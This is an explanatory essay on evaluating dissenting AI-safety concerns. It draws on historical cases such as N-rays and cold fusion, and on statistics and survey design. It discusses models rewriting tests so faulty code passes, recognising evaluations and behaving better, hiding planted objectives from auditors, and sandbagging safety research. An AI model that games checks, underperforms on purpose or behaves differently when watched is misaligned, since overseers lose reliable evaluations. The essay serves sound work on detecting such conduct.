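An idea is no more likely to be correct because scientists have ridiculed it. Ridicule would support the idea only if scientists ridiculed correct ideas more often than incorrect ones, which is unlikely.

Ridicule is no reason to dismiss a dissenter as a crank either, because it didn't lower the 1%. A sceptic can fairly start with a low estimate because most radical ideas fail, but shouldn't then lower it again because colleagues ridicule the idea. If scientists are better judges than this, and ridicule only half of correct ideas but 95% of incorrect ones, the share of ridiculed ideas that are correct falls to about 0.5%. Their ridicule is then informative, but only because some of them know of evidence against the idea, and a reviewer can ask them for it.

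Prusiner's head of department thought he was crazy, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute stopped funding him. Duesberg also became an outcast. Palevitz notes in *Show Me The Data* that both men were called "renegade" and that the accumulated evidence separated them. Readers may find it harder to judge Bauer by his evidence, because the radio programme Coast to Coast AM has advertised him as a guest on HIV/AIDS and Loch Ness monsters. That doesn't weaken his criticism of Langmuir.

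The 1% figure doesn't apply to concerns raised at an AI developer, because most of them aren't radical ideas. A claim that a model cheated in four logs can be true without overturning any established science, and 25% of such claims could easily be correct.

### Behaviour that may carry information

How people handle their own claim may be more informative than their personality or standing. The evidence for this is uneven.

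**Naming what would change one's mind.** In his 1982 paper, Prusiner called his idea "clearly heretical" and wrote that only purifying the agent and determining its chemical structure would settle the matter. He had already changed his mind once, having spent a decade expecting to find a small virus, according to the American Association of Immunologists. In *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, Rousseau (1992) considers the most important sign of self-deception to be never finding time for the experiment that could prove one wrong. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because Rousseau based it on three episodes that he already considered mistakes.

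**Making predictions that can fail.** If prions cause scrapie by converting a normal protein, mice without that protein shouldn't get the disease. In 1993 a team led by Charles Weissmann in Zurich reported that they didn't. A virus that needs the protein to infect cells could also explain this, so the result didn't convince everybody. Duesberg's theory implied that haemophiliacs on the same clotting products should die at similar rates with or without HIV, but they didn't. The case for this behaviour is the strongest of the four because it follows from probability theory: a predicted result that would be surprising if the claim were false must raise the odds that the claim is true. But somebody has to check the prediction, since making one is easy.

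Some systematic studies have tested whether researchers who share their data make fewer errors, and their results conflict. In 2011 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that psychologists who wouldn't share their data tended to have weaker evidence and more statistical errors, but they looked at only 49 papers. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues later found no relation between data sharing and inconsistent statistics. Some people who are wrong are very open. Blondlot gladly repeated his measurements for the visitor who discredited him, and Lemoine told colleagues where to find his logs. Openness is valuable mainly because it lets others find the mistake. An employee who can't share data may lack access to it.

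**Answering criticism without shifting the claim.** A dissenter who shifts a claim under criticism is not necessarily wrong. Bauer points out that scientists routinely adjust the details of a theory to protect its core, and often they are right to. Some adjustments do look bad in hindsight, such as those made to defend polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the 1960s and turned out to be contaminated. When an analysis found organic matter in 25 samples, polywater's leading champion, Boris Derjaguin, replied that only those 25 were contaminated. When Rousseau found impurities in his own samples, supporters said that theirs were clean. First reactions can also mislead. When Langmuir showed a physicist named Barnes that his readings had nothing to do with the voltage he was supposedly testing, Barnes immediately blamed gas in the tube, but within about two years he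 and his colleague had published a note saying that they couldn't reproduce their result. The evidence for this behaviour consists of anecdotes like these.

It is more useful to ask whether the revised claim is easier or harder to test. Suppose the engineer first says that the model cheats, then says, after a colleague finds 50 clean logs, that it cheats only when it can edit the test files. That shift is helpful because someone can now compare tasks where the model can edit the files with tasks where it can't.

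The engineer may instead say that the model cheats only when nobody is watching. This could be true of an AI model if the insiders who spoke to Axios are right about hidden reasoning, so the reviewer shouldn't reject the claim just because it sounds like an excuse. The reviewer should ask the engineer to describe a situation that would look unmonitored to the model but in which somebody could still see what it did.

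Employees will learn to display all four behaviours if a company rewards them, and confident people will probably learn fastest. It is therefore more useful to ask dissenters for these behaviours than to judge their character by them. The company should ask the same of the people defending the official view, who may never have said what would make them stop trusting their evaluation.

AI developers should decide whether a concern is correct without considering the personality, rank or reputation of the people involved. Reviewers should ask each side to share its data and to name an observation that would prove it wrong.

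## Turning a concern into a test

Once each side has named an observation that would prove it wrong, somebody has to go and look for it. Until then, the engineer with four suspicious logs and the head of the evaluation team are mostly arguing about each other's judgement. They can turn this into a question about the model in four steps:

1. Restate the concern as a prediction. "The model cheats" becomes "the model rewrites its tests in about 2% of coding tasks", since the engineer found four cases in 200.
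2. Agree, before anyone runs anything, which results would count for the prediction, which would count against it, and which would settle nothing.
3. Test blind where possible, so that the people judging the results don't know which ones are supposed to show the behaviour.
4. Have somebody else repeat the test.

Supporters of N-rays skipped the third step, and supporters of cold fusion never managed the second.

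### The missing prism

To detect Blondlot's N-rays, an observer had to judge by eye whether a faint light had become brighter. Many physicists in Britain and Germany saw no change. According to The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907), some of Blondlot's defenders replied that only the more sensitive brains of the "Latin races" could perceive the rays. This let believers dismiss a failed replication by blaming the observer.

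In 1904 physicists at a British Association meeting decided that one of them should visit Blondlot's laboratory in Nancy, as The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell* recounts. They chose Robert Wood, an American expert in optics. Wood went there in September, stayed for about three hours and described what he did in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprinted in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*:

- Blondlot's side claimed that a spark changed in brightness when a hand blocked the rays. Wood couldn't see it, so he asked them to watch the spark and tell him when his hand was in the way. They never got it right.
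- An aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and Blondlot, who didn't know, went on reporting the same pattern, according to APS's *September 1904*.
- Wood asked Blondlot and his assistant to work out which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong three times out of three, and blamed fatigue.
- Holding a steel file near the eyes supposedly made a dim clock face easier to read. A piece of wood, secretly swapped for the file, worked just as well.

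Three wrong answers about the prism are informative, even though someone who was guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight. Someone who could see the spectrum well enough to be right 90% of the time would do so only one time in 1,000, so the result is 125 times as likely if the person was guessing.

Wood didn't need to see the rays himself. He relied on observers who said they could see them, so they couldn't use their usual excuse that a skeptic's eyes weren't sensitive enough.

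Wood also distrusted the photographs of the spark. The experimenter made them in five-second exposures, moving the plate by hand, and could have unintentionally exposed one side slightly longer. Wood proposed a test that he thought would take a day. It would use two sealed screens that looked identical, one containing wet paper, which supposedly blocked N-rays, and the other dry paper. One person would choose a screen for each photograph and record the choice, while another took the photographs without knowing which screen was in place.

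A French journal later proposed a similar test with sealed boxes, some holding tempered steel and others lead. Blondlot refused, calling the phenomena "far too delicate for such a trial". By then most people had stopped believing him. Hines cites a historian's finding that after Wood's letter, the French Academy received only one more paper confirming the rays.

The sealed screens are a better model for a company than Wood's trick with the prism, because both sides know about the test in advance and neither can complain of being caught off guard. Wood's trick worked, but an employee who secretly tampered with a colleague's experiment would deserve the resentment that followed.

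### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through a cell with a palladium electrode in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They said the cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

Pons and Fleischmann's claim that they had produced heat by fusing deuterium implied a prediction that other people could check. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), written by a panel for the US Energy Department, states that if fusion produces one watt of heat, the known reactions must also produce roughly a trillion atoms of helium or tritium every second. Pons and Fleischmann had reported a billion times fewer neutrons than the heat they claimed would require.

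Chemists and physicists at Caltech started trying to repeat the experiment the next day. They had a neutron detector 100,000 times more sensitive than Utah's, but no proper description of what Pons and Fleischmann had done. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes how they twice guessed the wrong chemical to dissolve in the water. They worked out the size of the cell from newspaper photographs, using Pons's finger for scale. When a rumour spread that the palladium had to be cast, some of them stayed up until about three in the morning melting it, though Pons and Fleischmann had used ordinary extruded wire.

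Several false signals also turned up. A Geiger counter reacted to the radium on a researcher's watch, a burst of "neutrons" came from a faulty connector, and a cell that seemed to run hot had a dying battery in its temperature sensor. When the neutron count rose from six to eight, the chemists got excited. The physicist Steve Kellogg bet them pennies that the next count would return to the background level, and he always won.

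On 1 May, 39 days after the announcement, the Caltech group presented its negative results at a physics meeting in Baltimore. Its paper, *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989), appeared in August and reported no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium. The Los Angeles Times article *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research* reported that the Energy Department's panel had already found the evidence unpersuasive in a draft that summer. The panel's final report followed in November. In *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, Greco (2021) counts 13 of 18 experiments in the final report as finding no excess heat.

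The panel didn't say it had disproved every claim. Even the strongest supporters agreed that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so when a careful experiment found nothing, they could say the effect just hadn't appeared that time. Nobody had agreed beforehand on conditions under which it had to appear.

That gap still caused problems thirty years later. Physics World's *'Cold case' of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reported that Google had spent $10 million on a team of about 30 researchers to re-examine cold fusion, and that they had published their results in *Nature*. The team tested 420 samples of nickel powder, which other researchers had said gave off excess heat, and found no excess heat. But supporters say that fusion starts only when palladium has absorbed enough deuterium, and the team passed that threshold just twice in several dozen attempts.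 The team found no evidence for cold fusion but left the question open.

(Some of the same researchers have since raised fusion rates by 15% in a palladium target, according to *The Thunderbird Reactor*. This doesn't rescue the 1989 claim. They bombard the target with high-energy deuterium ions, and the process uses far more energy than it produces, as Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) explains.)

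Most of the correction took weeks, whereas the first big Danish study of the MMR vaccine came out four years after the scare began. Cold fusion could be tested quickly because many laboratories already had what they needed, and the predicted effect would have been obvious with a good detector. The panel estimated that Americans had spent several tens of millions of dollars on these experiments. At Caltech, up to 20 people worked on them, and they occupied a nuclear astrophysics laboratory for months. The spending was easier to justify because the University of Utah was asking Congress for about $25 million to set up a research centre, and a real effect would have been worth vastly more. Much of the waste came from laboratories having to guess at details that Pons and Fleischmann could have supplied on the first day.

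### A test for the engineer's claim

The engineer should start by saving the evidence, because the company may update the model or delete the logs within days. Anyone repeating the work will need:

- the complete transcripts, including the instructions the model received, any reasoning it wrote out, and everything its tools returned
- the exact version of the model, since several versions can share a product name
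- the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are
- the files, tools and permissions the model had, and the version of the software connecting it to them
- the number of logs the engineer read, including the uneventful ones, and how they chose them

People probably forget the number of logs searched more often than any other detail, yet four cases in 200 logs is a very different finding from four in 50,000. Even with all these details, a model may answer the same prompt differently the second time, so repeating the test means comparing how often the behaviour happens. One failure to reproduce a particular log shows very little.

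The engineer and the team head then write down the test. They might agree to do 1,000 new runs and to define cheating as changing a test so that faulty code passes.

| Runs with cheating | What both sides agree it will mean |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | The engineer's claim holds up |
| 4 to 9 | Unclear, so do more runs |
| 3 or fewer | The model cheats much less often than the engineer claimed, if at all |

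If the true rate is 2%, the test should find about 20 cases, and the chance of finding at least 10 is over 99%. The company still has to decide whether a lower rate is acceptable, and whether to hold the launch while the test runs.

The transcripts are hard to judge because a model that edits a test may be cheating or fixing a broken test. A reader who expects cheating will tend to see it, much as Blondlot saw the spectrum he expected. So someone should mix in transcripts from an older model that nobody suspects, remove the labels, and have two people judge them all without knowing which model produced which.

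Companies often use another model to read the transcripts. If it wrongly flags 1% of transcripts that show no problem, 1,000 runs will produce about ten false positives. Those alone would be enough to make the engineer's claim seem confirmed, so a person should read every transcript the model flags.

### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the chance that 1,000 runs miss it is

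$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, a tester needs roughly $3/p$ runs.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 1,000 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Almost zero | About 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | About 300,000 |

The same formula shows how weak a rebuttal can be. A colleague might answer the engineer with 50 clean logs, but a model that cheats 2% of the time would produce 50 clean logs in a row about 36% of the time.

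A negative result puts an upper limit on how often a behavior is likely to occur. If a model doesn't cheat in 1,000 test runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate of cheating is below about 3 in 1,000. A model that handles a million tasks a day could stay within that limit and still cheat almost 3,000 times a day.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. If one task in 1,000 makes the model cheat every time, someone who runs 100 tasks ten times each has done 1,000 runs but has about a 90% chance of never including such a task. Trying many different tasks is usually better than repeating a few.

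Testers can also focus on situations where the behaviour is most likely, for example by giving the model coding tasks that it can't complete without cheating. This takes far fewer runs and can show that the model will cheat under some conditions, but not how often it cheats in ordinary use.

### Planting a problem to see who finds it

Sometimes people suspect that something is wrong but have no specific prediction to test. Testers then have to search for a problem, and finding nothing means little unless we know how often such searches succeed. One way to find out is to plant a problem deliberately and see whether testers find it.

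*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) turned the concern that a model might hide its objective into a test. The researchers trained a model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model adopted the objective of exploiting those flaws, and further training taught it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. This suggests that access matters, but one team without it is too few to show that.

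METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found it unsurprising that auditors could catch behaviour so broad and easy to trigger. It considered such results weak evidence of whether auditors would catch rare or subtle behaviour.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger set of targets in *AuditBench*, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent investigate each one 16 times with every set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in about 36% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings of text for the target to continue.

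Results varied widely around these averages. The agent did well against models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but the best tools helped little against those that had learned it from examples and had the tougher training against confessing. Real misbehaviour probably arises more as it did in the second group, since nobody writes a model a description of it. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model since replaced by newer ones, so today's agents may well do better.

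Figures like these let a reviewer put a number on a clean audit. If the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and the audit would find such a problem 36% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate only to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.64}{0.1 \times 0.64 + 0.9} \approx 6.6\%$$

This assumes that the audit never raises a false alarm and that real problems are as easy to find as planted ones, though real ones are probably harder to find.

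### When the model recognises the test

More runs don't help if the model can tell it's being tested and behaves better as a result. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test routine, and researchers found the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

Wood only had to hide the setup of his apparatus from people, but testers working with a language model also have to hide the test setup from the model.

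Reading the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion isn't enough. METR argued that Claude Opus 4, the main model in the Anthropic report it reviewed, might have learned during training to recognise evaluations without ever saying so. It recommended directly measuring whether a model can tell evaluations from real use, especially after training it to do this well. If the model still can't, its good behaviour in tests is much more reassuring.

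Suppose the engineer's four cases came from real work, and 1,000 runs in a test environment then produce no cheating. A model that cheats 2% of the time would have less than one chance in 100 million of completing all those runs without cheating, so luck isn't a plausible explanation. Either the model recognised the test, or the test tasks differed from the real ones in some other way.

To find out which, the testers can rebuild the four original tasks with their real files and surroundings and run each one several hundred times. If the cheating returns, they can add obvious signs of a test, such as a folder named "evaluation", and see whether the rate of cheating falls again. They should also keep reading a random sample of the model's real work inside the company, the only setting they don't have to imitate.

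### Who should run the test

Everyone who could run the test has some weakness.

| Tester | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The dissenter | Knows exactly what they saw | Wants to be right, and may stop as soon as the behaviour appears |
| The responsible team | Knows the model and has the tools | Chose the tests that may have missed the problem |
| An internal review team | Has good access and didn't make the original decision | Has the same employer and often the same assumptions |
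| An outside evaluator | Has less at stake in the launch | Depends on the company for access, and takes time to arrange |

The person who raised the concern and the team responsible for the system can share the work of testing it. Wood asked why people who saw N-rays couldn't do a series of experiments together with people who didn't, and the cold fusion panel recommended that rival groups exchange materials. At an AI developer, the dissenter could write the prediction and confirm that the set-up matches what they saw, and the responsible team could supply the tools. An internal review team could then run the test and keep the labels hidden until the judging is over. An outside evaluator is worth the extra time when a mistake would be very harmful or when outsiders need to trust the answer.

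Anthropic tried both kinds of review in 2025, for a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) describes several rounds of revision with the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team and with METR, both of which saw evidence that the public didn't.

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or reject each one. Some concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The follow-up question was enough to uncover this without a new experiment, because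 Anthropic already had the evidence.

METR also asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage. That reply does not cover anyone who thought the report was wrong but did not see a policy violation.

METR wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what employees believed, but by publication it had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. It couldn't directly verify some of the figures it received. Anthropic could check METR's text for confidential information before publication, although METR says the company changed nothing. The review took about ten weeks, too long to settle a concern about next week's launch. But a follow-up question like METR's takes only minutes to ask,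 and an internal reviewer can ask it too.

Before testing begins, an AI developer should have both sides write down the prediction, the number of runs and what each result would mean. It should have someone outside the responsible team run the test. It should report a negative result as an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs under the conditions tested, along with any reason to think the model recognised the test.

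## Collecting expert opinions without losing the minority

Sometimes nobody can run the right test in time. For example, testing whether a model could do a junior researcher's job with better tools would require building the tools and then giving the model the job for a few months. A company that must decide next week will usually ask its staff instead. This is reasonable, because people who use a model every day know a lot about it. But the way the company collects their opinions can hide real disagreement, and a badly worded question can make people seem to disagree when they don't.

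### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to determine whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a detailed case that the model wouldn't cause harm by pursuing goals of its own. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule this ability out, so they were no longer much use. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

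Anthropic asked them whether three months of work on the model's tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model take actions and keep track of a task) could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own area. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought it could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted those five people, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic concluded that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

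METR later examined the survey because Anthropic also relied on it in a risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up.

| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
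| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it doesn't mean the person answered no to this question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected the company to correct its report.

### Following up on one side only

Anthropic was right to ask the five what they had meant. If some of them had misread the question, they weren't really dissenting, and it would have been a mistake to act on their answers. But some of the eleven may have misread it in the other direction, and Anthropic doesn't report checking their answers in the same way. Estimates of how much the model raised people's productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. If the person who reported 700% also thought the model was unlikely to replace a junior colleague, it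 would have been worth asking that person to explain too.

Suppose a company surveys 100 people, of whom 20 believe that a model has crossed a threshold and 80 don't. One in ten people in each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer, so 26 people say yes: 18 believers and 8 others. If the company rechecks only those 26, it corrects the 8 mistakes but ends up with 18 believers instead of 20, because it misses the two who said no by accident.

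In this example, 18 is closer to the truth than 26, so a one-sided follow-up can be better than none. But it can only lower the count. If a quarter of the 18 also back down when someone from the evaluation team messages them, the count falls to 13 or 14, and the company has lost a third of its dissenters even though nobody acted in bad faith.

METR pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five people hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

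### What an answer of "unlikely" could mean

METR's more serious objection was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 0.1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. If all fifteen people privately thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though few people would find a 40% chance of crossing a safety threshold reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

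The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. The title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the heading above the main question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do, but rated it a minor issue.

It also considered 16 responses a small sample. If 10% of a company's technical staff believe a model has crossed a threshold, the chance that a random sample of 16 includes none of them is

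$$0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$$

or nearly one in five. Even a unanimous no from 16 people is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with about 17% of the staff disagreeing.

A bigger sample wouldn't help if most people are wrong about how useful the model is. METR found in a 2025 trial that experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still be poor judges of the effect. The choice of respondents also matters. Anthropic included people in ordinary roles because its heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well.

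Pooling the answers can also hide a correct minority. Anthropic asked people about their own areas, so the two who thought the model could already replace a junior researcher might have been right, and so might the other 14. That wouldn't have met Anthropic's threshold, because Anthropic expected a model that met it to get many positive answers across most or all areas. But it would have been useful to know which areas the two worked in.

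METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, mainly because of its own tests of the model and because the public had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. Anthropic had been fairly cautious. It called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared a report on the risk of sabotage as though Opus 4.6 might have crossed the threshold. A mistaken survey would therefore have done less damage than usual.

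METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing any researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. This objection became more important later. By August 2026 Anthropic was seeing signs that its models were getting better at automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 5 November METR estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought this was probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall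 rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Neither statement shows that the five people were right in February. Both concern later models, and speeding up research is different from replacing a junior researcher.

### Writing answers down before anyone talks

Opinions can also converge when nobody follows up with anyone. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw nothing, some saw the average of their group's answers, and some saw every answer. They earned more for accurate estimates, so they had no obvious reason to agree with others out of politeness.

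When the students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together, but their collective estimate didn't become more accurate. The correct answer tended to end up near the edge of the group's narrower range. The students also became more confident, although they had been given no new facts about Switzerland.

Here is how the same thing could happen at an AI developer. Five reviewers privately estimate the chance that a model has a dangerous capability:

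| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the average | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| After seeing the average | 10% | 10% | 12% | 13% | 25% | 14% |

An executive who sees only the second row will think the reviewers roughly agree, and won't know to ask E why the danger seemed as likely as not. E may have read something the other four haven't.

People may still benefit from conferring. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model to argue that influence can help or harm, depending on how diverse and how accurate the group is to begin with. Also, the students in Zurich exchanged only numbers, while colleagues can exchange reasons and evidence.

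*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some idea of what discussion can achieve. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model. Four of them scored each proposal on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The study compared each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so a rise in agreement couldn't come simply from giving in to a partner.

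Before the discussions, people agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards, agreement was 49% across all judgements and 68% for those in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Agreement on strongly confident judgements was already 59% before anyone talked, so confidence seems to have mattered at least as much as discussion. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so the rise from 59% could easily be chance.

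The transcripts are perhaps more useful. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and another 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. A short conversation can fix both. But 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. If disagreements like these disappear in a meeting, someone has probably conceded without being persuaded.

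A company can get the benefits of discussion and still protect minority views by having people write down their answers, discuss them, and answer again, then keeping both sets. It should ask anyone who changed their mind why they did. Someone who realized they had misread a log has a good reason to change their answer, but if they changed it because everyone else seemed sure, the company has reason to count their first answer.

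### Real dissenters and appointed ones

When everyone in a meeting agrees, managers sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this practice in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). They compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which one member openly played devil's advocate. People exposed to the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions to the problem, even when the other groups knew that their devil's advocate really held the view being argued.

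One likely explanation is that nobody has to persuade a devil's advocate, whereas a sincere dissenter will still disagree after the meeting. The others can listen politely to a devil's advocate, feel that they have considered both sides, and carry on. The result is suggestive at best, because it concerns how many good ideas people have in a laboratory, not whether they correctly judge a dangerous technology. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments also found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they simply followed an expert's advice.

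An appointed critic therefore seems better than no critic but worse than someone who actually holds the dissenting view. If two of the sixteen people in a survey say that a model can already replace a junior researcher, the company should invite them to make their case rather than ask one of the other fourteen to imagine it. An employee who fears reprisals could make the case anonymously in writing.

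### The surprisingly popular answer

Counting votes works badly when only a few people have the relevant evidence. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) instead proposes asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer, then choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. The correct answer, "no," therefore gets more votes than people predicted.

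Now suppose a company asks 100 employees whether a model edits its own tests. Thirty of them have come across signs of this, think it is 60% likely, and vote yes. The other 70 think it is about 16% likely and vote no. All of them understand that about 30% of staff would have noticed signs if the model did edit its tests, and that about 5% would think they had noticed some if it didn't. Someone who gives the claim a probability of $p$ should then predict a share of yes votes equal to

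$$0.30p + 0.05(1-p)$$

| Group | Vote | Belief that the model edits its tests | Predicted share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people | Yes | 60% | 20% |
| 70 people | No | 16% | 9% |

On average, respondents predict that about 12% will vote yes, but 30% do. "Yes" is surprisingly popular, so the method selects it even though it lost the vote 70 to 30.

This works because anyone who is unsure whether the model edits its tests will predict a share between 5% and 30%. If the model does edit them, the real share is 30%, which is higher than predicted. If it doesn't, the real share is 5%, which is lower. The method therefore gives the right answer either way, provided that people reason as the example assumes.

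Real people don't reason so neatly. Still, Prelec and colleagues found that the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote, in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It can fail in several ways that matter to an AI developer:

- A group can be larger than expected because its members share a mistake. If 5% of staff come to believe that a chatbot is sentient, and everyone else assumes that almost nobody does, "yes" will be surprisingly popular whether or not it is true.
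- People may not have the same question in mind. Some of those who answered Anthropic's survey were apparently thinking of a different threshold, so comparing their votes with predictions would have meant very little.
- If nobody has seen any sign of a problem, there is no informed minority to find.
- In a group of 16, one person changing their vote moves the result by about six percentage points, which can be enough to reverse it.
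- Employees who know how the method works can help their side by predicting that few people will agree with them.
- Once people have discussed the question, they know how everyone will vote. Their predictions become accurate, and the surprise disappears.

The extra question takes each person about a minute to answer, so this method could be an easy way to discover that a minority may know something the others don't. Somebody could then ask them what it is. Labs would be unwise to let the method decide whether to launch a model.

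### Letting a model sort the concerns

A company with hundreds of concerns and few reviewers may want an AI model to pick out the important ones. Baig and colleagues built their dataset to test whether models share experts' judgement of safety research. They selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time.

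With 92 pairs, someone who guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from a coin. Most of the other models were within that range. Newer models haven't closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found that two of them scored near chance and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A low score could be bad luck, or a model could prefer different things from the researchers. It could also be doing badly on purpose. (An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, underperforms on safety research tasks, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #194*, but the cause may be different.)

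Some errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, Fable 5 reached 69%, so better prompting might help a good deal.

Other studies of research proposals conflict. *LigBench* (2026) found substantial agreement between a language model and PhD-level AI researchers on 100 pairs of ideas. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), the best AI judge, the fairly old GPT-4.1, matched a human panel's ranking of proposals less closely than individual reviewers did. The rank correlation was 0.42 for the model and 0.57 for the reviewers, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones.

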